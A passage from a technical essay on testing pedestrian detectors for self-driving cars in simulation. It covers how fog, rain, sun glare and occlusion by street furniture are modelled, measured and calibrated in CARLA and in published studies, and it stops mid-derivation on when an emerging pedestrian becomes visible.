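The scores are average precision at an overlap of 0.5. For the detector trained on clear images, most of the loss came from missed vehicles. Recall fell from 0.62 in clear air to 0.25 in the densest fog, while precision fell only from 0.81 to 0.69.

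These scores cover cars, vans and trucks. FogDrive has no pedestrian labels yet, although Panwar and colleagues say they are preparing them. A pedestrian has far fewer pixels than a car at the same distance, so the vehicle scores probably can't substitute for pedestrian scores. They also don't cleanly measure detection of nearby vehicles, because the labels extend to 100 metres. At 50 metres' visibility, a vehicle 100 metres away keeps 0.25% of its contrast, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image. The detector is therefore penalised for missing vehicles that are effectively invisible. At the bus shelter, with a visibility of 20 metres, the coat and the panel 30 metres away would differ by only about half a brightness level, so there is no reason to extend a sweep at that distance to lower visibilities.

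Panwar and colleagues also tested programs that remove fog from an image before detection. The best recovered between 40% and 50% of the lost average precision. One program, a neural network that they had tuned on FogDrive, produced images far closer to the clear originals than a simple method from 2009 did, but the detector did no better with them overall. They measured closeness with PSNR and SSIM, two common scores that compare images pixel by pixel or in small patches. So a high score on these measures doesn't guarantee that a detector will produce similar results on two images. This is a problem for simulated rain because researchers have used the same scores to check its realism.

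The names of fog levels are a poor guide to density. Foggy Cityscapes is a well-known set of street photographs with added fog. In Panwar and colleagues' comparison of earlier datasets, its densest fog has a visibility of 150 metres. FogDrive's "light" fog has about the same visibility. The thinnest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, at 600 metres, would leave the pedestrian at the bus shelter with 86% of their contrast.

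In *SCOPE*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) applied the same fog equation to a CARLA dataset that does include pedestrians, but they give their three fog levels as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per cubic micrometre, apparently a count of droplets. Converting that count to visibility requires the droplet size. Even if the droplets were only a micrometre in radius, visibility at the lightest level would be about a twentieth of a millimetre. The unit is presumably a mistake, and without the correct unit nobody can compare this fog with the fog in other studies.

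### How rain changes the picture

Rain puts streaks across the image, adds a faint haze, leaves drops on the lens or windscreen, and wets the road. These effects depend on different things, so each needs its own model.

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it appears as a streak. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it travels 65 mm in a 10-millisecond exposure and 6.5 mm in a 1-millisecond exposure. FogDrive's camera has a focal length of 537 pixels, so two metres from that camera the longer streak would cover about 17 pixels and the shorter one fewer than two. The longer streak is also much fainter, because the drop covers any one point along it for only 3% of the exposure, compared with 31% for the shorter one. Bigger drops fall faster and leave longer, wider streaks. The camera needs longer exposures at dusk, so the same rain then leaves longer,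 fainter streaks.

To render rain, Gamerdinger and colleagues rebuilt the scene in three dimensions from the depth image and placed streaks between the camera and the background. Their software adjusted the length of the streaks for focal length, aperture, shutter speed and distance. For falling snow, von Bernuth and colleagues split one exposure into 30 moments, moved every flake a little between them and averaged the results. The same method suits raindrops, and it also captures the car's own motion, which stretches the marks towards the edges of the picture.

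**Distant drops.** Ten metres from the same camera, a 2 mm drop is a tenth of a pixel wide. Thousands of such drops blend into a haze that follows the fog equation. Its strength is easy to estimate if all drops have the same diameter D and fall at the same speed v. Rainfall of R metres per second puts R/v cubic metres of water into each cubic metre of air. Dividing by the volume of one drop gives the number of drops, and each removes about twice as much light as its cross-section would block. The result is

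β ≈ 3R/(D·v).

For rain of 50 mm/h in 2 mm drops, β is 0.0032 per metre and visibility is about 940 metres, so the pedestrian at 30 metres keeps 91% of their contrast. At the same intensity, 1 mm drops, which fall at only 4 metres per second, reduce visibility to about 290 metres and contrast to 73%. Drops of 0.5 mm, falling at 2 metres per second, reduce them to 72 metres and 29%. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because drops deflect part of the light by such a small angle that the camera still collects it in the right place. Even so, the same rainfall intensity can mean a light haze or something close to thick fog, depending on drop size.

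**Drops on the lens or windscreen.** A drop 2 mm wide on a windscreen 10 cm in front of FogDrive's camera would be about 11 pixels across. A pedestrian 30 metres away would be about 9 pixels wide and 30 tall, so one or two drops in the camera's line of sight could hide most of the pedestrian. Each drop also acts as a tiny lens, showing a distorted view of the street that is blurred because the drop is too close to the camera to be in focus. Gamerdinger and colleagues scatter drops over a surface in front of the camera and trace light through them, including reflections. Drop size and aperture matter most for this effect. Exposure time hardly matters, since the drops mostly stay still until a wiper or the wind moves them.

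Water darkens asphalt and makes it reflective, so the road may show an upside-down image of the pedestrian or a bright stripe from a shop window. A renderer produces this by changing the road surface, which requires a model of the whole scene. Gamerdinger and colleagues couldn't add it to finished images with their rain software, so they used CARLA's wet road instead. Drop size and exposure make little difference to the effect. It depends mainly on the amount of standing water, which depends on how long it has rained and how well the street drains. The road also stays wet after the rain has stopped.

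A single rain intensity in mm/h partly determines the streaks and the haze, but little about the windscreen or the road.

### An early test at 10 to 100 mm/h

In *Challenges of YOLO-Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain*, Kim, Jeon and Lim (2023) ran one of the earlier tests to vary simulated rain on a scale in mm/h. They recorded a single 20-second drive in CARLA, split it into 200 images and added rain at ten intensities from 10 to 100 mm/h. They then tested three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, without further training. The scores below are average precision for people.

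| Detector | No rain | 100 mm/h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 0.771 | 0.469 | 39% |
| YOLOv5x | 0.738 | 0.427 | 42% |
| YOLOv7x | 0.731 | 0.510 | 30% |

Scores fell gradually as the rain increased, and YOLOv7x misidentified raindrops as people in some images. The detectors are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design still deserves attention because it varied only the rain over the same drive.

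Its weak point is the link between the picture and the mm/h. Kim and colleagues set the rain with the formula

rainfall = 0.03 × number of drops + 3.88,

which gives about 200 drops in the image at 10 mm/h and 3,200 at 100. The formula comes from an earlier comparison with photographs of real rain at 10, 15, 25 and 30 mm/h, so everything from 40 mm/h upwards is extrapolation. With no drops at all, it still gives 3.88 mm/h. The comparison also judged realism by SSIM and PSNR, the same two scores that failed to predict detection in FogDrive.

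The formula behind the painted rain in the YOLO test changes only the number of drops, while in nature heavier rain also has bigger drops. Under the Marshall–Palmer formula, a standard description of natural rain from 1948, going from 10 to 50 mm/h raises the number of drops in a cubic metre of air by only about 40%. Larger and faster drops account for most of the extra water. The number of visible streaks rises by more than 40%, because the Marshall–Palmer count includes many tiny drops that a camera would never show as streaks. The YOLO test also left out the wetter road and the drops on a windscreen, so its "100 mm/h" is best read as a very large number of streaks.

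The test scene was also small, with eight people who appear 350 times in total. All three detectors scored higher on them than on the people in KITTI's real photographs, by 0.18 on average, so these eight were probably easy to find. Kim and colleagues took the broad similarity of the scores as a sign that the simulated data were reliable, which is generous because the comparison covered only dry weather.

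### What CARLA's fog and rain settings change

CARLA's built-in weather settings are not in physical units. In an older release, *WeatherParameters.h* limits settings such as cloudiness to a range of 0 to 100 without specifying a unit. The 2026 version of *Weather.cpp* shows how CARLA then processes these values.

CARLA multiplies its fog density setting by 0.001 and passes the result to the Unreal Engine, the video-game software that draws the scene. A setting of 50 becomes a fog density of 0.05. This differs from an extinction coefficient of 0.05 per metre because the engine applies its own scaling and thins the fog with height. Two other CARLA settings, for the distance at which the fog starts and how quickly it thins, can also change the picture while the density setting stays at 50. The multiplier can be adjusted from the engine's console. According to a comment in the code, a multiplier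 of 0.001 limits the density to 0.1, "too thin for a heavy-rain veil", which suggests that even the maximum setting may fall well short of thick fog.

If the engine's extinction is proportional to the slider setting, halving the setting raises a transmission of 17% to its square root, 41%, so the effect is not halved.

CARLA's precipitation setting scales the number of falling particles in direct proportion, so 50 produces half as many as the maximum, but it does not specify a rainfall rate in mm/h. The particles occupy a box that extends 40 metres ahead of the camera and 20 metres to each side. They fall at 10 metres per second in both light and heavy rain, while a real 2 mm drop falls at about two-thirds of that speed. The streaks have a fixed opacity, although in a real camera it would depend on the exposure time. The same setting also controls the strength of an effect that imitates rain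 on the lens and, under a heavily clouded sky, darkens the clouds.

CARLA has separate settings for precipitation, puddles and road wetness, which a sweep needs in order to vary each one independently. Puddles and wetness default to zero, so raising only the precipitation may produce heavy rain on a dry road.

The rain produced by a setting of "50%" can also change between versions of CARLA. According to comments in its code, rain had appeared on only one side of the view because the volume of rain didn't turn with the camera, and a disabled update had stopped the rain from following the cameras at all. The current code fixes both problems. A team that upgrades CARLA and repeats an earlier sweep at the same settings may therefore be testing different rain.

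### Artificial rain needs measuring too

The rain intensity set on a facility's control panel is unreliable, even though the water is real and a gauge can measure it. In the earlier figures from the CARISSMA rain field, the measured intensity was 13% below the setting at 10 mm/h and 38% below it at 50 mm/h. Xia and colleagues took these figures from ROADVIEW, a European research project that also measured the PAVIN platform in France. At PAVIN, a target of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, but targets of 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced only 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. Because the error varies with the target at both facilities, no single correction factor would fix either one.

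An average also doesn't show how much the rain varies within the field. At another facility, Xia and colleagues set the control to drizzle and measured the rain under one group of three nozzles, over an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They took readings at 45 points with a disdrometer, a laser instrument that records the size and speed of each drop. They treated each lengthwise line through the field as a possible test path, and found that average intensity ranged from 6.4 mm/h on one path to 15.8 mm/h on another.

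They then asked which real rainfall each path most resembles. For every point on a path, the method takes real rain of similar intensity from a library of more than 10,000 one-minute samples, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. It compares the mix of drop sizes and speeds and gives the point a realism score, where higher means closer to real rain. The path's equivalent rainfall is the average intensity weighted by those scores. If three points have 8, 12 and 16 mm/h and scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the equivalent rainfall is

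(0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 16) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 10.7 mm/h,

compared with a plain average of 12. The method adds an uncertainty band, which starts from the variation along the path. The band widens if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar gets a different response from a dummy 20 metres away than it does in real rain.

The two paths closest to the centre of the spray had the heaviest rain, equivalent to about 13 mm/h, and the least realistic drops, with scores of 0.23 and 0.25. Xia and colleagues preferred two other paths, with rain at 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h and scores of 0.43 and 0.46. One path near the edge scored higher, at 0.69, but its rain was uneven and the lidar registered too many points on the dummy.

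Much of the sprayed water fell as small, slow drops, which are less common in real rain of the same intensity. By the haze estimate above, such drops remove far more light per millimetre of rain than larger, faster ones. At a correctly measured 50 mm/h, conditions in a spray hall may therefore be closer to fog than those in a real storm, and a detector that fails in the hall might work outdoors.

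Equivalent rainfall is a better measure than the control panel setting, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one facility and one nominal setting, and the library of real rain stops at 20 mm/h. Xia and colleagues tested the effect on a lidar but not on cameras, because lighting, exposure and background too easily influence camera measurements. The most relevant check for a camera-only pedestrian detector is therefore still missing. Ordinary measures of evenness had already favoured the same two paths, so the new method mostly confirmed an existing choice. The rain data for the second preferred path are also interpolated from neighbouring paths.

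The uncertainty bands are narrower than the variation in the rain itself. On the path with an uncertainty of ±0.31 mm/h, the intensity varied from point to point with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The smaller figure is the uncertainty in the path's average intensity, and a car on that path would drive through rain that varies considerably more.

### Calibrating a simulator setting

An engineer can avoid the fog slider altogether by leaving it at zero and applying the fog equation to clear images and depth images, as in FogDrive. Visibility is then exact by construction. If the simulator has to draw the fog itself, for example because the car must react to it during the run, the slider needs calibrating:

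1. Place pairs of black and white panels at chest height, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres from the camera, under an overcast sky. Confirm the distances with the depth camera.
2. Fix the camera's exposure and switch off bloom and other image effects. Most image files store brightness on a curved scale, so convert the values back to actual light intensity before doing any sums.
3. Record the panels in clear air and then at each fog setting, for instance in steps of 10. After a large change in cloud or sun, CARLA needs several simulated seconds to update the lighting, so wait about ten before recording.
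4. At each distance, divide the black–white difference in fog by the difference in clear air. The veil cancels, and the ratio is the transmission t.
5. Plot −ln t against distance. The points should lie on a straight line through zero with slope β, and the visibility is 3.0/β.
6. Repeat for every setting, then check a visibility between two of them before trusting the resulting table.

For example, if the panels differ by 180 units of light in clear air and by 133, 99 and 73 units at 10, 20 and 30 metres in fog, the transmissions are 0.74, 0.55 and 0.41. β is then 0.030 per metre, and the slider position corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres. If the line is straight but does not pass through zero, the fog probably starts some way in front of the camera. If the line curves, the fog isn't uniform, and no single visibility describes it. The table holds for only one simulator version, camera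 height and set of fog settings, so it should list all three.

The sweep should then use equal steps in contrast instead of slider position. Lowering the pedestrian's contrast at 30 metres to 80, 60, 40 and 20% of its clear-air value requires visibilities of about 400, 176, 98 and 56 metres. Equal steps in visibility would put most of the runs where contrast changes little.

No single measurement captures all four effects of rain, so rain has no equivalent of the black and white panels. The engineer can choose an intensity and a realistic mix of drop sizes, calculate the streaks from the camera's exposure time, and add the haze through the calibrated fog setting. Drops on the windscreen and water on the road remain separate parameters, each given as the share of the surface covered. A crude streak filter needs particular care because it can make the detector's confidence jump from one frame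 to the next. If only CARLA's precipitation slider is available, the run should be labelled with the slider value, such as "precipitation 50", and the software version, not a figure in mm/h.

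## Setting the sun angle to produce glare

The sun's altitude above the horizon and its azimuth (compass direction) specify its position exactly. The amount of glare is harder to predict because it also depends on where the camera points, how the lens handles stray light and how the camera sets its exposure. A run recorded only as "sun altitude 10°" may contain no glare.

### What low sun does to a camera

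Each pixel on a camera's sensor can record only a limited amount of light. Above that limit, the pixel is saturated and stores the same white however bright the scene is. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) describes an extreme case in which sunlight on the windscreen saturates a visible-light camera just before the car leaves a tunnel.

A camera can reduce saturation by shortening its exposure, but shadows then turn black. When the sun is behind the pedestrian, the side facing the car is in shadow, so the pedestrian becomes a silhouette. The outline may stay sharp while the face and clothing disappear.

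Scattered light does more damage to the outline. Dust and scratches on the lens, along with the edge of its aperture, scatter some of the sunlight across other parts of the image. In the fog example, the coat and shelter panel had brightnesses of 60 and 110. If scattered sunlight adds 200 to both, they reach 260 and 310, but an ordinary image stores nothing above 255, so both turn white and the edge between them vanishes. Halving the exposure lowers them to 130 and 155, and the edge returns with a difference of 25 levels instead of 50.

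Flare spots come from light that bounces between the surfaces inside the lens. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, point out that modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light and that the light forming a flare spot must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor. A flare spot therefore usually gets less than a ten-thousandth of the source's light. That can still matter, because a high sun is roughly 500,000 times as bright as an ordinary daytime sky. Even a spot ten times as wide as the sun's image could add about half the brightness of the sky.

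A wet road adds glare by reflecting the sun. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, a 2026 study of lane detection, describes how reflected sunlight is worst when the road lines up with the sun, and how a wet surface can hide lane markings completely. The reflection appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. For a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, the reflection is about 15 metres ahead when the sun is at 5°, and about 30 metres ahead, at the feet of the pedestrian by the bus shelter, when the sun is at 2.5°. Wet asphalt is rough, so the reflection stretches into a long bright stripe that can run behind the pedestrian's legs.

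### Glare and darkness

A sun below the horizon can't shine into the lens, so it produces darkness rather than glare. Darkness is a different weakness with different remedies, but the two are easy to confuse because a simulator controls both with the same sun altitude setting.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* used sun altitudes of −10°, 23.33° and 56.67° in its first set of CARLA runs, so its "low sun" was below the horizon and the scene was at night. A later case study in the paper combines an altered stop sign with what it calls severe sun glare, but also lists the sun at −10°. Either the sun had set or the angle is a misprint. In both cases, the study provides little evidence about glare, because the five detectors' average confidence at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres was about 0.40, the same as for the altered sign under a high sun.

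Small changes in the sun's altitude near the horizon can greatly affect the lighting. According to a comment in CARLA's weather code, the simulator's sunlight used to drop from 100,000 lux at an altitude of 1° to 5 lux at −0.5°. The current code fades it gradually, down to almost nothing at −10°. It also switches on the street lights at 0.8°, so runs just above and just below that altitude differ in street lighting as well as sun position.

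The simulated sun may also be too bright at the lowest altitudes, including 1°, even if the simulated lens scatters too little of its light. Another comment in the code lists a real sun's illuminance as about 400 lux on the horizon, compared with 100,000 overhead. For the bus shelter, the glare runs should stay at 1° or above, with darkness tested as a separate condition.

### Where the sun has to be

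For a level camera, the angle θ between the sun and the camera's axis (the direction in which it points) is given by

cos θ = cos(altitude) × cos(azimuth difference).

The azimuth difference is the horizontal angle between the sun and the direction the camera faces. At an altitude of 10° and an azimuth difference of 20°, cos θ is 0.985 × 0.940 = 0.925, so the sun is 22° off the camera's axis. The camera tilts with the car on a hill, so if the road climbs at 5°, a sun straight ahead at an altitude of 10° is only 5° off the axis.

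CARLA measures the sun's azimuth relative to the map, so the engineer has to subtract the car's heading to get the sun's direction relative to the car. In one CARLA study, the sun was ahead of the car at an azimuth of 180° on one stretch of road and 270° on another.

The next thing to work out is whether the sun is in the picture. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* page lists a default image of 800 × 600 pixels, a 4:3 shape, with a horizontal view of 90°. The view extends 45° to each side. Because the picture is three-quarters as tall as it is wide, it extends upwards by the angle whose tangent is 0.75, or 37°. The sun is in the picture if the azimuth difference is no more than 45° and

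tan(altitude) ≤ 0.75 × cos(azimuth difference).

The highest altitude that meets this condition is 37° straight ahead and 28° at the sides, with an average of 34°. A uniform grid covers 360° of azimuth and 90° of altitude, so the share of runs with the sun in the picture is

(90/360) × (34/90) = 0.094.

The sun would be outside the picture in more than nine runs in ten. In the rest, it may still be far from the pedestrian. At 30 metres, the head of a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 0.8° above the horizon, or about 5 pixels above the centre of the image, while a sun at 10° is 70 pixels above the centre.

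A better grid is dense around the camera's axis. Altitudes of 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25° combined with azimuth differences of 0, ±5, ±10, ±20 and ±40° give 63 runs, all with the sun in the picture. A uniform grid would need about 670 runs to produce 63 with the sun in the picture. Another 15 runs can cover the sides and rear at altitudes of 10, 40 and 70°, since low sun behind the camera also changes the scene by casting long shadows.

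The engineer should then check that the sun is visible. A building 10 metres tall and 100 metres down the road hides the sun when it is lower than 5°. Hüger's prototype identified glare from the image's share of bright pixels and its high contrast. This test suits images with silhouettes, but it could miss glare when scattered light has lowered contrast across the whole image.

Choosing a place and a time of day can also produce glare, but it gives less control. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) placed a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V where the sun rose straight ahead, with three other cars merging into its lane. The detector got 38.3% of the images wrong. They searched for features the failures had in common and found a rule that included a time no later than 8:00. The detector failed on 83.4% of new images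 that fitted the rule. The rule also specified the weather, one car's heading and another's colour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sun.

### Camera settings that decide the result

With the same sun position, glare may hide a pedestrian in one simulated camera's image while another camera shows them clearly. The difference depends mainly on the camera's settings for exposure, bloom, lens flare and dynamic range (the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record at once).

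CARLA's cameras normally adjust their exposure automatically. CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026) has separate settings for how quickly they adapt to brighter and darker scenes. According to a comment in the code, a new camera, left alone, takes seconds to adapt from its default exposure. The car covers the 30 metres to the pedestrian in 2.2 seconds, so a camera created at the start of the run could spend the whole approach at the wrong exposure. The current code makes the exposure settle by the second image, but older versions may need a warm-up period. The sweep is worth running twice, once with fixed exposure to separate the sun's effect from the camera's response, and once with the automatic exposure that the real car would use.

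Bloom spreads a glow around bright pixels, while the lens-flare setting imitates reflections in the lens. CARLA's project turned bloom off by default, so according to a comment in the weather code, the sun in the simulator's main window had no glow. Colour cameras have their own bloom setting, so an engineer who judges the glare by the main window may see something different from what the detector receives.

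Without lens effects, a renderer draws the sun as a small white disc, which would cover about 11 of the 480,000 pixels in the 800 × 600 image. The pedestrian would still be backlit, but no scattered light would cover them in the image, so a detector that passes the test could still fail behind a dusty windscreen.

Adding a lens effect helps only if the software still has the sun's true brightness when it applies the effect. Suppose the sun is 50,000 times as bright as the brightest value the image can store (255), and a dirty lens spreads 5% of its light evenly over the picture. This adds about 15 brightness levels to every pixel. If the software first reduces the sun to 255, the same lens adds only 0.0003 levels. Real scattering is strongest near the sun, so the glare over a pedestrian close to it would be stronger than this average.

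Flare added to finished photographs has the same problem. Liu and colleagues note that it may not match the strength of the light source, because an ordinary image does not preserve how strong the source was. *FlareX* (2025) contains 9,500 flare patterns made by adjusting the position, colour, size and shape of components such as streaks. These patterns add variety, but a physical simulation would also have to calculate how the components constrain one another.

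A measured flare pattern is a better starting point. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) describes photographing a strong light in a dark room while a motorised stage turned the camera through many angles. CARLA's camera code can take an image as the pattern for its bloom, so an engineer could try an image measured with the car's own lens and windscreen. The pattern changes with the angle of the light, so a single image would probably suit only part of the grid.

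A simulated camera can also make glare look worse than it would in the car if the car's camera has a wider dynamic range. Some car cameras have a large and a small light detector in each pixel. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the small detector was 100 times less sensitive and kept detail where flare had saturated the large one, which made a motorcyclist in front of headlights easier to see.

### The openpilot sun and fog sweeps

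*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) measured how openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, responded as the sun was moved all the way around a car in CARLA. The car started 125 metres behind a stationary vehicle, accelerated to 30 mph and had to stop for it. The test did not include a pedestrian.

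They first put a real Toyota RAV4 on rollers and fed simulator images to openpilot, with the radar disabled. For each run, they divided openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle by the true distance and averaged the result. A ratio above 1 means openpilot overestimated the distance. Across 45 runs, the average ratio had a correlation of −0.89 with each run's shortest time to collision, so runs with higher ratios tended to come closer to a collision.

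The large sweeps replayed one recorded path and fed the images to openpilot's vision model, without a real car. Ratios from such replays also predicted the real car's closest calls, with a correlation of −0.90, though only across nine averages.

| | Sun sweep | Fog sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 333 | 95 |
| Conditions varied | Altitude 0–90°, azimuth 0–360° | Fog setting 5–100% |
| Other weather | Clear | CARLA's heaviest rain |
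| Vehicle ahead | Black saloon car | Ambulance |
| Result | Lower distance estimates with the sun straight ahead; worst results with it behind and to the right | Little effect up to about 40%, then a steady decline |

Glare from straight ahead lowered openpilot's distance estimates, which leads to earlier braking. In tests, the RAV4 likewise kept the largest safety margin for both the saloon and the ambulance when the sun was ahead at an altitude of 10°. When the car followed a moving vehicle, however, the same glare made it stray further from the lane centre and from its target distance. Beck and colleagues could not explain why glare made stopping safer.

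They attributed the poor results with the sun behind and to the right to shadows from roadside pillars. If so, the worst angle could differ from street to street, which is a good reason to keep some runs with the sun outside the picture.

Under glare, openpilot still estimated the distance to the vehicle, and the estimate happened to shift in the safer direction. A detector that misses a pedestrian gives no distance estimate to shift, so this result doesn't show that glare makes cars safer around pedestrians. Beck and colleagues don't report the camera's exposure or bloom settings, so it is unclear how strong the glare was. With an evenly spaced grid and the 4:3 camera described above, only about 31 of the 333 runs would have had the sun in view.

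Beck and colleagues estimated that crashes would become imminent above a fog setting of about 60%, based on the relationship they had found with the real car, but they did not run the RAV4 at those fog levels. The heavy rain was present throughout, and the percentages are CARLA settings with no stated visibility. The sun-angle and fog sweeps were separate, so they don't show what happens when low sun shines through fog.

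### Glare in Adver-City

Glare is one of six weather conditions in *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024), a CARLA dataset built to test how vehicles and roadside sensors can share what they detect. Its 110 scenarios take place on five stretches of road, each with sparse or dense traffic. Glare occurs only by day, while the other conditions also have night versions.

Karvat and Givigi define glare by name and example but do not give a sun angle. Their cameras have a resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 100°, so with the sun straight ahead, a level camera would capture it at any altitude up to 34°. The label could therefore cover very different amounts of glare. One of the five roads is curved, so the sun's angle to the camera also changes during a drive along it.

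The camera-only test used YOLOv8, trained on ordinary photographs, on images from the main car's front camera.

| Condition | Sparse traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rain | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| Heavy rain | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| Fog | 48.6 | 41.4 |
| Fog with heavy rain | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| Glare | 38.7 | 38.9 |

Karvat and Givigi call glare the hardest daytime condition, although in sparse traffic it tied with the combination of fog and heavy rain. Heavy rain at night was much harder, with scores of 21.5 and 27.7. The table has no score for clear days, so it doesn't show how much glare reduced detection.

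Adver-City does not give a separate score for pedestrians. They are its most frequently labelled objects, but the main benchmark, which combines data from several vehicles, left them out because the original model could detect only cars. The low scores are still a good reason to include glare in a sweep, especially as the 21-factor study had too few images with lens flare to be conclusive. To find the sun angle at which a detector stops detecting the pedestrian at the bus shelter, an engineer would have to add sun positions to Adver-City's open-source scenarios and score pedestrians separately.

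## Hiding pedestrians behind street furniture

Occlusion had the strongest effect of the 21 factors that Bayzidi and colleagues studied. A signpost hides only part of a pedestrian, so it tests whether a detector can recognise a person from the parts still in view. A bus shelter can test how quickly the detector responds, because it hides the whole body until the pedestrian walks out. A sweep needs both tests, since a detector that copes well with partly hidden pedestrians may still react too slowly when one suddenly appears.

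Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets out test layouts with partly and fully hidden pedestrians in *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). For partial cover, a pole, a litter bin, parked bicycles or a row of bollards stands just in front of an adult's path across the road. For full cover, a child emerges from behind parked vehicles.

### Pedestrians who stay partly covered

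Euro NCAP's poles are 7, 12 or 23 cm thick and stand 1 to 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian's path. From 30 metres away, the thickest pole hides a strip about 24 cm wide, nearly half of a body 50 cm across, and the thinnest hides about 15%. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h passes behind the thickest pole in about half a second, so how much of the body is hidden changes from frame to frame.

Even if the pedestrian stands still, the hidden share of the body can change as the car moves. If the pole is 2.5 metres to the side of the car's centre line and the pedestrian is 1.25 metres beyond the pole, the hidden strip shifts sideways by 25 cm, half the width of the body, as the car closes from 30 metres to 10. It is simpler to fix the camera at 10, 20 and 30 metres in turn and move the obstacle each time until it covers the intended share.

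A simulator can measure that share exactly:

1. Freeze the scene and render a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the pedestrian. Count them.
2. Remove the obstacle, leave everything else in place, and count again.
3. Divide the first count by the second and subtract the result from one.

If the pedestrian covers 64 pixels with the shelter in place and 160 without it, the occlusion ratio is 1 − 64/160 = 0.6. *Occlusion for Free* used this double rendering for 3,293 pedestrians in CARLA and classed anyone less than 80% visible as occluded. The shelter has to be a separate object, since an engineer can't remove one that is built into the street model. At long range, it helps to render the masks at a higher resolution than the camera's, because a few pixels can change the ratio noticeably.

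Published occlusion ratios need checking before anyone compares them. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the "occlusion ratio" that divides visible pixels by total pixels, so 0.3 means that 70% of the person is hidden. CityPersons instead compares a box around the visible part with a box around the estimated whole body. If a pole runs down the middle of a pedestrian, the box around the visible parts is as wide as the whole person, so this method gives an occlusion of zero even when the pole hides nearly half the pixels.

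### Occlusion scales and detector results

The datasets also define heavy occlusion differently. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues list what share of the pedestrian is hidden for some common labels.

| Dataset | Low | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | under 40% | 40–80% | over 80% |
| CityPersons | – | under 35% | 35–75% |
| Caltech Pedestrian | – | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | – | up to 50% | over 50% |
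| KITTI | "fully visible" | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

A pedestrian who is 38% hidden is labelled as having low occlusion in EuroCity Persons and heavy occlusion in CityPersons. The label varies even within CityPersons, because *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* extends "heavy" to every pedestrian who is more than 35% hidden. A sweep should therefore report the occlusion ratio itself.

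*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) tested seven detectors on 820 pedestrians, sorted into ten bands from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden. Correct detections usually fell markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, though RetinaNet's did so from about 30% hidden. Two fast detectors, SSD and SSDlite, still found most pedestrians who were 60% hidden, but with roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. On one image, SSD returned 84 boxes, of which one was correct. Some bands hold only about 55 people, so a recall of 50% in such a band could be off by 13 percentage points by chance.

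Newer detectors still miss many occluded pedestrians. In *Occlusion for Free*, a YOLOv8x detector trained on KITTI missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. Some of that increase is probably due to distance rather than occlusion.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors, including the more recent YOLOv12, and reported results by which joint was hidden. The small YOLOv12 model's miss rate was 33 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. Further training on CityPersons reduced the gap to 21 points. For Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained specifically on pedestrians, the gap was 6 points. A newer general-purpose detector is therefore not necessarily safer when a litter bin hides a pedestrian's ankle.

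### Why covered legs are harder

Legs are bigger than heads, so the earlier finding that hidden legs matter more than a hidden head isn't quite a comparison at equal occlusion ratios. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues adapted a rule that doctors use for burns to estimate each part's share of the visible body: 9% for the head, 18% for each leg, 9% for each arm and 36% for the torso. A panel that covers both legs hides 36% of the body, as does a sign that covers the head, the upper torso and both upper arms. A sweep should include both, because they may give different results at the same ratio.

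The panel is probably worse, for two reasons. Legs have a distinctive shape, and detectors seem to use it: in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the miss rate was 6.8 points higher for pedestrians with straight legs close together than for those with legs apart or bent. The scoring rule may also contribute. Legs make up about half of a person's height, so a box around only the visible upper body overlaps the full box by about 0.5, which is the minimum for a hit. If the sign hides the top third instead, a box around the rest overlaps by about 0.67 and counts as a hit. The scoring rule explains only some of the misses, because many detectors infer the full height. In *Occlusion for Free*, 15% of the boxes on largely occluded pedestrians were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1% on visible ones.

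Covering the head seems to matter less. Gilroy and colleagues split their 820 pedestrians by whether the head was visible and ran three of the detectors on each group. In both groups, performance fell as more of the pedestrian was hidden, and they concluded that these detectors did not depend on the head in particular. In the Caltech street images, obstacles usually hide the lower body and leave the top visible, so a larger share of the runs should use low obstacles.

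### When the pedestrian comes into view

For an emerging pedestrian, the engineer has to know when detection first became possible. Take a plan of the street with the camera on the car's centre line. The shelter's edge is a metres to the side and x₁ metres ahead. A line from the camera past that edge moves a/x₁ metres sideways for each metre forward, so at x₂ metres ahead it is

a·x₂/x₁

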